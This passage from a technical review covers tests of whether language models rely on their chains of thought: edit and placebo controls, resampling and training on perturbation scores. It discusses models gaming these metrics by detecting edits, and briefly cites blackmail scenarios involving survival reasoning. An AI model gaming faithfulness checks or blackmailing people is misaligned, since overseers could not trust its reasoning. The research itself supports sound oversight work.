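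The most important difference is that a language model in training can raise its score by starting to rely on its reasoning steps. The wrapper could only react to the test, because its rules left the explanations unchanged. Hsia and colleagues' result therefore shows that this kind of score can rise without the property it is meant to measure, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent would raise the score that way or by making the model rely on its steps.

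A score can stop tracking what it is meant to measure even if no one builds a wrapper. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard, which scored each system's explanations by how well the sentences it cited as evidence matched those people had marked. These scores correlated poorly with human ratings of the explanations and became less informative the more they were used. However, the study examined how good the explanations seemed to readers and assumed that they were faithful.

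### The nearest evidence from language models

No known study has shown a language model learning to detect edits because its training rewarded changed answers. Two studies from 2026 come closest, by training models on perturbation-test scores.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, sampled several chains for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring chains and, in some versions, also trained it to avoid the lowest-scoring ones. They used edits only to rank the chains, not as training text, so the training was very unlikely to teach the model directly how to react to edits. The experiment shows whether raising the score on one test also raises the scores on the others.

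The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA after training on the test that adds mistakes. Each score is the average drop in the original answer's probability. A higher score counts as more faithful, except for paraphrasing, where the ideal is zero.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 0.097 | 0.191 |
| Early answering | 0.121 | 0.119 |
| Filler text | 0.155 | 0.163 |
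| Paraphrasing | −0.022 | −0.038 |

The score used in training doubled, while the scores on the early answering and filler text tests barely changed. If the model had come to rely much more on its reasoning steps in general, those two scores should have clearly risen too.

Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and training method. Sun and colleagues suggest that training for sensitivity can damage a model's ability to keep its answer when only the wording changes. The 8 of 12 result is weak evidence by itself, since 12 coin tosses give at least 8 heads about a fifth of the time.

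Other results from the same study suggest a real change in reasoning. In 40 of 48 comparisons, training on tests that edit the chain also improved scores on a measure that alters the model's stored knowledge instead of its text. Learning to react to odd text would not obviously improve those scores. But on OpenBookQA, training on the test that adds mistakes produced the smallest gain of the four training targets, about a fifth of the gain from training on the measure itself.

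In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used perturbation tests as rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers and, in some versions, high scores on the perturbation tests. They then measured its accuracy on five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

| Training reward | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.0 |
| Correct answers only | 41.8 |
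| Correct answers and early answering | 34.2 |
| Correct answers and adding mistakes | 43.0 |

With the early-answering reward, the model did worse on new puzzles than it had before any training. Yu and colleagues report that rewarding models for their scores on existing tests can lead them to write less informative chains, explore less and correct themselves less often. One would expect a reward for changed answers to reduce self-correction, because a model that catches an inserted mistake and keeps its answer gets no reward.

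One proposed reward uses a frozen copy of the model, saved before training, to read the altered chains. The model in training then can't earn the reward by reacting to alterations, though it could still learn to write chains that are easy to disrupt. The experiments with existing rewards do not show whether the trained models had learned to detect edits, since a drop in accuracy on new puzzles could have many other causes.

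### When reading is the easier solution

The opposing argument is that training will favour reading the reasoning if the edits are varied and fluent enough. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025), another version of the CSR paper, warns that a model could learn a superficial rule if the edits always swapped the same signs. Its learned editor is meant to prevent this by varying the edits.

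Suppose a developer uses $k$ kinds of edit, and a model needs effort $u$ to learn to notice each kind and effort $v$ to learn to read the steps. Reading works for every kind of edit, so it takes less effort to learn when $ku > v$. The developer can make this more likely by using more kinds of edit, which raises $k$, or more fluent edits, which raises $u$.

In Jia and Mu's example of a fluent edit, the original step has someone with 5 apples buy 3 more, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8. The edit changes the 3 to a 7, for a total of 5 + 7 = 12. The equation is still true, so the model has to compare the step with the question to recognise the edit, and by then it has already read the step. Carrying the 12 forward takes little extra learning, because a language model's basic training teaches it to continue the text in front of it.

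CSR's loss gives this argument some mathematical support. Let $p_y$ be the probability of answer $y$ before the edit and $q_y$ its probability afterwards. A model computes a raw score $z_y$ for each answer and converts these scores into probabilities. If we treat the probabilities before the edit as fixed, the divergence that CSR tries to increase changes with the raw score after the edit as follows:

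$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_y} = q_y - p_y$$

Training thus pushes up the answers that gained probability from the edit and pushes down those that lost it. In the crayon problem, suppose an edit lowers the probability of 12 from 0.9 to 0.8, raises that of the implied answer, 28, from 0.05 to 0.15, and leaves 7 at 0.05. Training then raises the raw score of 28 and lowers that of 12 by equal amounts, and leaves that of 7 unchanged. So a model that already follows its steps a little should learn to follow them more.

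The same formula can also favour a detector. If the edit only makes the model less certain, raising the probabilities of both 28 and 7 from 0.05 to 0.1, training pushes both up equally. This starting point is also plausible, because G. and Lindsey found that surprising text can make a model's next predictions less certain. What the model learns may depend on how it reacts to edits before training. If so, training would favour reading on problems where the model already needs its steps.

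The argument from variety is weaker if different edits share a signal. Surprisal rises after many kinds of edit, so a model might need to learn only one cue instead of $k$. CSR's edits also all introduce inconsistency. Akter and colleagues report a COS on GSM8K of 71.3% with fixed swaps, 82.1% with more diverse swaps and 85.1% with the learned editor. Training on more varied edits could have raised the score because the model learned to read its reasoning or because it learned to notice more kinds of edit. CSR's tests with harmless edits are better evidence that the model reads its reasoning.

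Even if the edits are perfectly fluent, a model could pass the test without relying on its reasoning. It could work out 8 from the question, notice that the edited step gives 12, and answer 10. It would have read the step, but its answer on an unedited chain would still not depend on the chain. Fluent edits remove the superficial cues, but the model would still be rewarded for any answer other than the original. No known study has trained the same model on crude edits and on fluent ones and compared how often each version gives the answer implied by the edit.

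## Controls that hold the strangeness of the edit fixed

Editing a chain of thought usually changes what a step says and also makes the text look odd, and either change could affect the model's answer. Experimenters can separate the two effects with placebo edits, which look as unusual as content edits but leave the implied answer unchanged. Placebos in drug trials serve the same purpose, because taking any pill can change how a patient feels.

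In the pencil problem, a school has 15 pencils and buys 6 boxes of 12. The model writes 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 + 15 = 87. The table gives four replacements for the first step. After making each replacement, the experimenter deletes the rest of the chain and lets the model continue.

| | Looks natural | Looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| Implied answer changes | 5 × 12 = 60. | 6 × 12 = 62. |
| Implied answer stays at 87 | 12 × 6 = 72. | 6 × 12 = 72. A sheet holds 4 × 8 = 42 stickers. |

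The equation 5 × 12 = 60 looks natural because it is true, and a model could misread the number of boxes on its own. The line about stickers is false, since 4 × 8 is 32, but it is irrelevant to the question.

A model that relies on its steps should change its answer after both edits in the top row and keep 87 after both edits in the bottom row. A model that only reacts to odd text should change its answer after both edits in the right column and keep it after both in the left. CSR's swapped signs belong in the top right cell, where both models change their answers. LIFT's irrelevant facts are closer to the bottom right cell, except that they also remove a step. LIFT rewards the model for moving away from its answer after this edit.

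### Subtracting the placebo change rate

If the content edits and the placebo edits look equally odd, the change rate after placebo edits estimates how often odd text alone moves the answer. Subtracting it from the change rate after content edits leaves an estimate of how often the content moved the answer. Suppose the experimenter also makes 100 placebo edits to the chains of the reader and the detector, with these invented results:

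| | Reader | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Change rate after content edits | 80% | 80% |
| Change rate after placebo edits | 5% | 75% |
| Difference (points) | 75 | 5 |

The detector's 5 points are too few to count as evidence of reading. If $c$ and $p$ are the two change rates and each comes from $n$ edits on separate questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c) + p(1-p)}{n}}$$

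which is 5.9 points for the detector. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 3,500 edits of each kind. Making both edits to the same questions usually helps, because hard questions then raise both rates together.

A high placebo rate also leaves little room for the content to show an effect. If the detector switches 75 answers whatever the edit says, reading the steps can change at most the other 25. Suppose the two causes act independently. The share of cases in which the content would have moved the answer by itself is then

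$$\frac{c - p}{1 - p}$$

or 79% for the reader and 20% for the detector. A difference of 5 points could therefore hide a fair amount of reading.

*VERS* (2026) describes a similar problem with edits to a model's internal state. The researchers changed the state to make the model express doubt in its next paragraph, and used a random change of the same size as a control. At low strength, the intended change raised the share of paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. They kept the strength low because stronger random changes also affected how often the model expressed doubt, so the test could no longer show that the meaning of the edit mattered.

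An experiment in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) supplies real numbers for the subtraction, though with edits to the question instead of the chain. The model under test reasons in internal vectors, not words, and has to work out which of two destinations a network of links leads to. The researchers changed one link in 345 questions, once so that the correct answer stayed the same and once so that the other answer became correct. A search program confirmed which answer was right each time. If every wrong answer was the other option, their accuracy figures give these rates:

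| Training epoch | Chose the other answer after an answer-changing edit (%) | Chose it after an answer-preserving edit (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.6 | 20.6 | 42.0 |
| 16 | 43.2 | 13.3 | 29.9 |
| 48 | 20.9 | 3.2 | 17.7 |

At epoch 48, the model kept its answer after 97% of the harmless edits, but also after 79% of the edits that should have changed it. A model that ignores every edit has a low placebo rate too, so a low placebo rate is evidence of reading only if the content rate is high.

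### Why a fluent paraphrase is too weak a placebo

The paraphrases that Shihab and colleagues used to test the CSR-trained model belong in the bottom left cell of the table, and CSR's broken steps belong in the top right. If the detector reacts only to false equations and changes 5 answers in 100 after a paraphrase, the difference is 80 − 5 = 75 points, the same as the reader's.

The line about stickers closes this loophole because it contains the same kind of falsehood as the content edit. A model that switches answers whenever an equation is wrong will also switch after 4 × 8 = 42.

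A more selective detector could still pass by changing its answer only when the false equation is relevant to the question. We can catch it only by checking which answer it changes to.

The placebo can also make an honest model look bad if 4 × 8 = 42 leads it to start again and reach a different answer. Measuring the placebo rate both before and after training would help, because only the increase could come from training.

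### Matching the two edits

The subtraction is only as good as the match between the edits. The false line about stickers is an addition, while 6 × 12 = 62 replaces a step, so the placebo chain is longer and contains a change of topic. A closer match puts the irrelevant line in both chains and moves only the error:

| Edit | Text |
|---|---|
| Content edit | 6 × 12 = 62. A sheet holds 4 × 8 = 32 stickers. |
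| Placebo edit | 6 × 12 = 72. A sheet holds 4 × 8 = 42 stickers. |

Each version has one result that is wrong by ten, and the two have the same length and the same change of topic. The error still comes earlier in the content edit, but the experimenter can balance this by reversing the sentence order in half of the pairs. Placebo and content edits should also match in their position in the whole chain. CSR's editor learned to put most of its edits near the end of mathematics chains, so placebos spread evenly over the chain would be a poor comparison.

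The experimenter can use the model's token probabilities to check whether the two errors are equally unexpected. Suppose the model gives "62" a probability of 0.0005 after "6 × 12 =", and "42" a probability of 0.002 after "4 × 8 =". The surprisals (negative natural logs of the probabilities) are 7.6 and 6.2, so the content edit is somewhat more surprising. The experimenter could try other wrong results until the two surprisals are close. The probabilities should come from the trained model, since training may have changed them.

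Small formatting details also need to match. When Napa and colleagues had a model paraphrase the first half of a chain, they told it to keep the whitespace and other formatting as close to the original as possible. In another of their tests, a different model produced both the chains to be edited and the unedited comparison chains, so a model that could detect foreign text would have had the same cue in both groups.

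### Checking what an edit breaks

An experimenter also needs to know that a content edit breaks the logic of a chain rather than just making it read badly. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) faced this problem when building a benchmark for language models that judge reasoning. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful, and had a model rewrite one step in each, between 30% and 90% of the way through. They told the model to introduce a specific logical fault, such as a reversed comparison, swapped quantities or a misapplied rule, while keeping the step plausible by itself.

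They then checked whether the rewrites had broken the logic. Even where the new step was more than 90% similar to the old one, the edit had mostly changed numbers or operators that the argument needed. Three judge models all caught 79.8% of the faulty steps, and their accuracy depended on the type of fault, not on how much the wording had changed.

Mittal and Arike also showed the judges the original steps, to see how often they raised a false alarm:

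| Judge | Faulty steps flagged (%) | Correct steps flagged (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 81.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most faults but was the worst at telling faulty steps from correct ones. An experimenter who used it without measuring false alarms would overestimate how many edits had worked.

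Even with these checks, a judge could have gained some accuracy by noticing a change of writer, because a model had rewritten every faulty step while the correct steps were original. Having the same model rewrite correct steps without adding errors would control for this.

A judge should flag 4 × 8 = 42 as false too, so placebo edits need a different check, which is whether the edited chain still leads to 87. A program can work that out for arithmetic, as the search program did for the network of links. For open-ended questions, the experimenter would have to ask people or several strong models to finish the chain and compare their answers.

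### Letting the model write the replacement

Matching on surprisal reduces the strangeness of an edit but doesn't remove it. Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to a model's token probabilities and had it write sentences to insert into that model's reasoning. The insertions still had less effect than sentences the model wrote itself. The researchers concluded that the text has to fit what the model would write at that point, and that high token probabilities are not enough.

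In resampling, the model writes the replacement step itself. The experimenter cuts the chain just before a step and lets the model continue from there many times. Some continuations will begin with a step with a different meaning, and none contains text the model didn't write. Because a language model's continuation depends on the text before it, the answers that follow show the effect of having that step in the chain.

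*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a measure of each sentence's importance. Let $S_i$ be the sentence under test.

1. Keep everything before $S_i$ and let the model write a new sentence $T_i$ and finish the chain, 100 times.
2. Keep $S_i$ as well and let the model finish the chain, 100 times.
3. From the first group, discard every chain in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. A second model scores the similarity in meaning, and the cutoff is the median score.
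4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two groups.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, here between the answers without the sentence and the answers with it:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\bigr)$$

$A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the chain contains $S_i$, $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer when the model writes a new sentence in its place, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

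One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes up to four binary digits, so the model first considered 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal, and its expected accuracy rose sharply. Suppose that 80% of chains with this sentence end in 19 and 20% end in 20, while chains with a different sentence split 30% to 70%. With these invented numbers, the importance is

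$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58$$

The early answering test, which here made the model answer immediately after sentence 13, missed that sentence's role because the sentence only starts the calculation. Across 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had higher importance than sentences that did calculations.

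Because a removed idea often returns later in the chain, Macar and colleagues resample from wherever it reappears until it stays away, and call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. They then calculate importance using only the chains in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\bigr)$$

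In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. An overseer might have taken those statements for the motive.

### Inserted sentences compared with resampled ones

Macar and colleagues also tested how well inserted sentences could steer a model away from blackmail and, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing. The sentences included expressions of doubt, ethical concerns and proposed alternatives. They came from the researchers, other models, or the same model's reasoning in other chains. They usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, and the direction of the effect was inconsistent. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point in its reasoning, in some cases stopping the behaviour entirely.

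The researchers also recorded how often the model carried on as if the sentence were not there. They repeated this on mathematics problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No local effect, blackmail (%) | No local effect, whistleblowing (%) | No local effect, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, another chain | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
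| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

Sentences from the same model's other chains should match its style, yet in the blackmail scenario the model ignored them as often as the other inserted sentences. Fitting the context seems to matter more than style. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a sentence that fits the context may also say something more relevant. For example, after a plan that depended on a guess, the resampled sentence was an objection that the idea was speculative, while a handwritten one expressed only the model's uncertainty. This difference in content may explain part of the resampled sentences' larger effect.

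The pattern reversed in mathematics, where the model ignored resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. CSR, LIFT and CoSR all used mathematics problems, so the finding that written edits have weak effects may not apply to them.

Strangeness seems to have made edits less effective on released models in the two decision scenarios. It would make edits more effective on a model trained to switch answers after odd text. Resampling should correct both errors, because the model writes the replacement step itself. A model that switches its answer after seeing 6 × 12 = 62 would then have nothing odd to react to. If a CSR-trained model often changed its answer after edits but rarely after resampled steps with a different meaning, that would suggest it had learned to detect edits. No known study has made this comparison.

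### Where resampling tells little

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations at every sentence of 20 chains means about 288,000 in total. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to analysis after the fact than to monitoring a model as it runs. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used 50 continuations per step and still had to leave out chains of more than 600 steps when they tested a small model in its longer reasoning mode.

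Resampling also often reproduces the original step. A competent model asked for 6 × 12 will write 72 almost every time, and if only 3 of 100 continuations differ, the estimate depends on those 3 answers. Bogdan and colleagues warn that importance estimates become unreliable with fewer than about 10 different continuations. They found that calculation steps produced fewer alternatives than planning steps did. CSR's sign swaps target calculation steps, so resampling is least reliable for the steps that matter most in a test of CSR.

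One way around this is to take the edit from the model's own reasoning about a slightly different problem. If an experimenter asks about 5 boxes, the model will write 5 × 12 = 60, and the experimenter can move that step into the chain for 6 boxes. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did something similar with an agent that moves files and must leave locked ones alone. They gave it reasoning written for a history that differed in the state of one lock. The agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history, still in the prompt, contradicted it.

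Their controls make it unlikely that the agent was responding only to the presence of text. Replacing its reasoning with the same number of dots did not reproduce the benefit of that reasoning. Reasoning from an unrelated episode and an accurate table of the locks did not reproduce it either. The agent used two small open models that had not trained on edited reasoning, so the experiment shows that the method works but does not show what CSR or LIFT would do.

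Du and colleagues measure a reasoning step's advantage, which is the change in the probability of the final answer when the step is added. Zero advantage doesn't show that the model ignores the step, because the model may be able to solve the problem from any point. Their example is a long logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly wherever it restarts. A step that works out one part may be logically necessary, since a different value there could produce a wrong answer. But the model nearly always gets that part right, so including the step doesn't raise its chance of success, and the advantage is zero.

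They also criticise the use of KL divergence. Suppose 60% of chains end in 87 with or without a step, but the step changes the shares of two wrong answers from 10% and 30% to 30% and 10%. The divergence is 0.22, although the step did not change the probability of 87. Advantage avoids this problem by tracking the probability of a single answer. For one small model, fewer than 2% of steps changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 points with high confidence.

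### Making the edits familiar through training

A developer can train a model on unusual inputs until they are no longer unusual to it, instead of making the edits look natural. Researchers who study image and text classifiers have tried this for years because their tests also remove parts of the input.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's accuracy. An image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet photographs. Blanking out a random 90% of each image cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on images with 90% blanked out reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth therefore contained most of the needed information, and the first classifier failed mainly because the blanked-out images were unlike any it had trained on.

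Their method, remove and retrain, applies this to explanations that rank pixels by importance. The researchers blank out the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, train a classifier from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. As a control, they repeat the process with the same number of randomly chosen pixels. For several popular ranking methods, accuracy fell no further than it did with random pixels.

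Hooker and colleagues showed what goes wrong without retraining by using artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They ranked the 12 useless features first and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in remove-and-retrain scores connected with how blurry a ranking is.

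Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the usual argument against unfamiliar inputs. They argue that, for one trained model, confidence undoubtedly fell because the experimenter changed the input. They object to such inputs instead because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. If a classifier trains on single words and never sees the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, its response to that token depends largely on accidents such as its random starting parameters, and so does any explanation that uses the token.

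They therefore added a second copy of each training text, with between 50% and 95% of the words hidden and the same correct label. If $x$ is the text, $\tilde{x}$ the copy with hidden words and $y$ the label, the loss for each pair is in effect

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with hidden words rose by up to 22.9 points. Explanation scores often got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness score of the best explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues explain that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs, where a search can more easily find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

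Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of missing text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words, leaving half of each batch intact and hiding a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. This did not lower performance on intact texts on any of 16 datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did worse on fully hidden texts than if it had always chosen the most common label.

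They also tested whether hidden words had become familiar to the models by comparing a model's internal activity on a new text with its activity on validation texts with hidden words. The test gives the probability of a difference at least that large if both come from the same source. Only the models trained on hidden words passed consistently. Passing can't prove that an input is familiar, but a similar test could reject placebo edits that affect a model's internal activity differently from content edits.

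### Rewarding the correct answer or the reaction

CSR also makes edits familiar by training a model on edited text, but with a different target. In Hase and colleagues' loss, both terms push the model towards the same correct label, so training doesn't reward it for reacting to the gaps themselves. If its confidence still falls when certain words are removed, its prediction probably depended on them. CSR subtracts a divergence, which rewards the model for reacting to the edits. Familiarity with the edits could then make the score less trustworthy, because the model has had practice in recognising them.

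For placebo edits, a developer could use the safer target and train the model to keep its answer. The same target would be a mistake for content edits. A model trained to answer 87 after 6 × 12 = 62 would be learning to ignore or repair its reasoning. LIFT carries the same risk because it ends disrupted reasoning with the correct answer. The problem is smaller when words are hidden, because a gap contains no false claim for the model to overrule.

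Retraining also means that the test evaluates a different model from the one that produced the explanations, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining without certain pixels, those pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. Madsen and colleagues object that someone who relies on a deployed model needs to know about that model. They add that retraining takes a lot of computation and that removing inputs according to an explanation can leak the correct label to the new model. Their method and that of Hase and colleagues avoid the mismatch by including the altered texts in the original fine-tuning, so that the same model can be used for both the task and the test.

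That solution is available only to a developer who is still training the model. Fine-tuning a finished CSR model to keep its answers after placebo edits could erase the habit the evaluator was looking for, so the evaluator would do better to leave the model alone and run the subtraction. A developer who trains on placebos should hold back at least one kind for testing, since a model could learn to ignore false lines about stickers and still switch its answer after some other odd text. Madsen and colleagues' method also hasn't been applied to models that write chains of thought. They tested it only on models that fill in hidden words, and expect it to be harder to extend to models that generate text.

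## Checking where the answer moves

Placebo edits show how often odd text alone moves a model's answer, but a selective detector can still pass that comparison. The directional test is stricter, because it scores a model by its follow-through rate, so only the implied answer counts. The experimenter works out that answer in advance. If $\tilde a_i$ is the implied answer and $a_i'$ is the model's answer after edit $i$,

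$$\text{follow-through rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i' = \tilde a_i\right]$$

Suppose a theatre has 8 rows of 15 seats, 20 of the seats are broken, and tickets for the rest cost 3 dollars each. To find the revenue from selling every working seat, a model writes 8 × 15 = 120, 120 − 20 = 100 and 100 × 3 = 300. The experimenter changes the 120 to 130, deletes the later steps and lets the model continue. Continuing from 130 gives 130 − 20 = 110 and 110 × 3 = 330, so the implied answer is 330.

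| Model's answer | Likely explanation | Changed answer? | Follow-through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | It worked the 130 through the remaining steps | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | It ignored the 130 or corrected it | No | No |
| 390 | It used the 130 but forgot the broken seats | Yes | No |
| 130 | It repeated the last number in the text | Yes | No |
| 310 | Unclear | Yes | No |

The answer 390 shows that the test can miss cases where a model relies on its steps. If a model often makes slips like this, its follow-through rate will understate how much it uses its steps.

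In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose recording a prediction before the model answers, so that nobody can fit the prediction to the result. They have not yet reported results. The prediction can be as loose as "the answer will be larger", which 310 and 390 would also satisfy. A model that switched to a random number could pass about half the time.

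### Removing chance agreement

A model that switches answers for some other reason will sometimes hit the implied answer by luck. On multiple-choice questions, we can estimate how often. Let $c$ be the change rate, $h$ the follow-through rate and $k$ the number of options. As before, $r$ is the share of cases in which the model follows the edited step, and $e$ is the share in which it switches because the text looks edited. If those other switches spread evenly over the remaining $k-1$ options,

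$$c = r + e, \qquad h = r + \frac{e}{k-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{(k-1)h - c}{k-2}$$

With five options, a detector that changes 80% of its answers would give the implied answer 20% of the time, and the formula correctly returns a score of zero. A reader that also changes 80% of its answers but gives the implied answer 78% of the time scores 77%.

The formula is undefined for questions with two options because its denominator is zero. When an edit reverses the implied answer to a yes-or-no question, any changed answer must be the implied one, so the follow-through rate equals the change rate. The reader and the detector would both score 80% again, and only a comparison with placebo edits could distinguish them.

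Some wrong answers are usually much more common than others. The experimenter can get a better estimate by counting how often the model gives the answer implied by the content edit when it receives the matching placebo edit instead. Subtracting that rate also works for open-ended questions, which have no fixed number of options.

Guessing also inflates accuracy. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) compared accuracy with ordered and shuffled reasoning on three-option questions. It subtracted one third, the accuracy expected from guessing, from both figures, then divided the shuffled figure by the ordered one. A small Llama model kept only 6.8% of its above-chance accuracy when its steps were shuffled.

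### Edits with a known consequence

When reasoning is written in loose prose, it is hard to work out which answer it implies. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer.

| Dataset | What the model writes first | Edit | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A checklist for grading a chemistry answer | Flip items | Number of items met |
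| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | Flip answers | Supported or refuted |
| TabFact | A query that checks a statement against a table | Change a column or operator | True or false |
| CRUXEval | The values of variables as a Python function runs | Change a value | The function's output |

In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model writes that the variable `y` is 4 and answers 8. The researchers change the 4 to 7, so the written reasoning now leads to 14. The function and its input stay in the prompt, so a model that calculates directly from them will still answer 8.

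Somov and colleagues first check whether the model's answer follows from its own structure. If $\hat m_i$ is that structure, $\hat y_i$ the model's answer and $C$ the fixed rule, the share of cases that pass is

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat m_i) = \hat y_i\right]$$

In one failure, the model ticked four items on a chemistry checklist and then gave a grade of 6. A model can also pass this check by luck or by getting the same answer straight from the question, so the main measure adds a second condition. With $m_i^\star$ for the edited structure and $\hat y_i^\star$ for the answer after the edit,

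$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat m_i) = \hat y_i \;\text{ and }\; C(m_i^\star) = \hat y_i^\star\right]$$

The second condition alone gives a follow-through rate, which they also report.

On three of the four datasets, the strong score averaged about 18 to 23 points below the first score across 12 open models. Larger models did not always follow edits more often than smaller ones. On CRUXEval, the answers of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters agreed with its own record of the variables 74% of the time, but it gave the answer the edit implied after only 17% of edits, compared with 41% for Falcon 3, which has 3 billion parameters. The larger model could probably run many of the functions without the record.

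A model may also fail because it can't apply the rule. To test this, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the structure to a program that applied the rule. The gap between the two scores then fell below 3 points in most cases. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was difficulty with the calculation, although they think that capable models had been bypassing the record on CRUXEval. But a model only has to copy the structure to pass it to a program, so the small remaining gap doesn't show that the model would use the structure when answering by itself.

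AVeriTeC and TabFact are also weak directional tests because they have only two possible answers. RiceChem is a better test because there are several possible wrong grades, and the model has to count the ticked items to get the right one.

### Training towards the implied answer

A developer can use the implied answer as a training target. An early method that did this was FRODO, which Paul, West and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Making Reasoning Matter*. It trains one small model to write reasoning and another to answer from it. For each question $x$, the second model sees a correct chain $r_w$ with the correct answer $y_w$, and a counterfactual chain $r_l$ with the answer $y_l$ that this chain leads to. The counterfactual loss is

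$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l)$$

This loss is small only if the model gives the answer that the counterfactual chain supports. In the earlier crayon problem, changing a minus to a plus made the implied answer 28. If the model then gives 28 a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it instead gives the meaningless answer 7 a probability of 0.9 and 28 a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00. CSR's loss treated these two responses as equally good, and LIFT's score also measures only how far the model has moved from its original answer.

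FRODO also has a margin loss, which compares the model's raw score $h$ for the correct answer after each chain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - [h(x, r_w, y_w) - h(x, r_l, y_w)]\bigr)$$

The first minus sign in this version is a plus sign in the paper, but a plus would reward the opposite of the aim Paul and colleagues describe. Like CSR's loss, this term does not depend on which answer replaces the correct one, but unlike that loss, it stops rewarding further movement once the two scores are 1 apart. A third term trains the model to give the correct answer after the correct chain.

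In models with 770 million parameters, FRODO raised accuracy on four question sets by 4.7 to 5.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning chains. Paul and colleagues also measured how far accuracy fell when they gave a 3-billion-parameter model counterfactual chains written by GPT-4. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by 32.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9 with FRODO. The drop was 34.6 points without the counterfactual loss and 36.2 without the margin loss, so the counterfactual loss, which has a target answer, contributed more. But StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so the evaluation could not check whether answers moved in the direction that the training had specified.

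Somov and colleagues tried a similar target with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The preferred response gave the answer implied by the edited structure, and the rejected one kept the original answer. The table shows the results for Qwen-3 8B before and after training. The last column gives the share of self-consistent cases in which the model also followed the edit, calculated by dividing the strong score by the self-consistency score.

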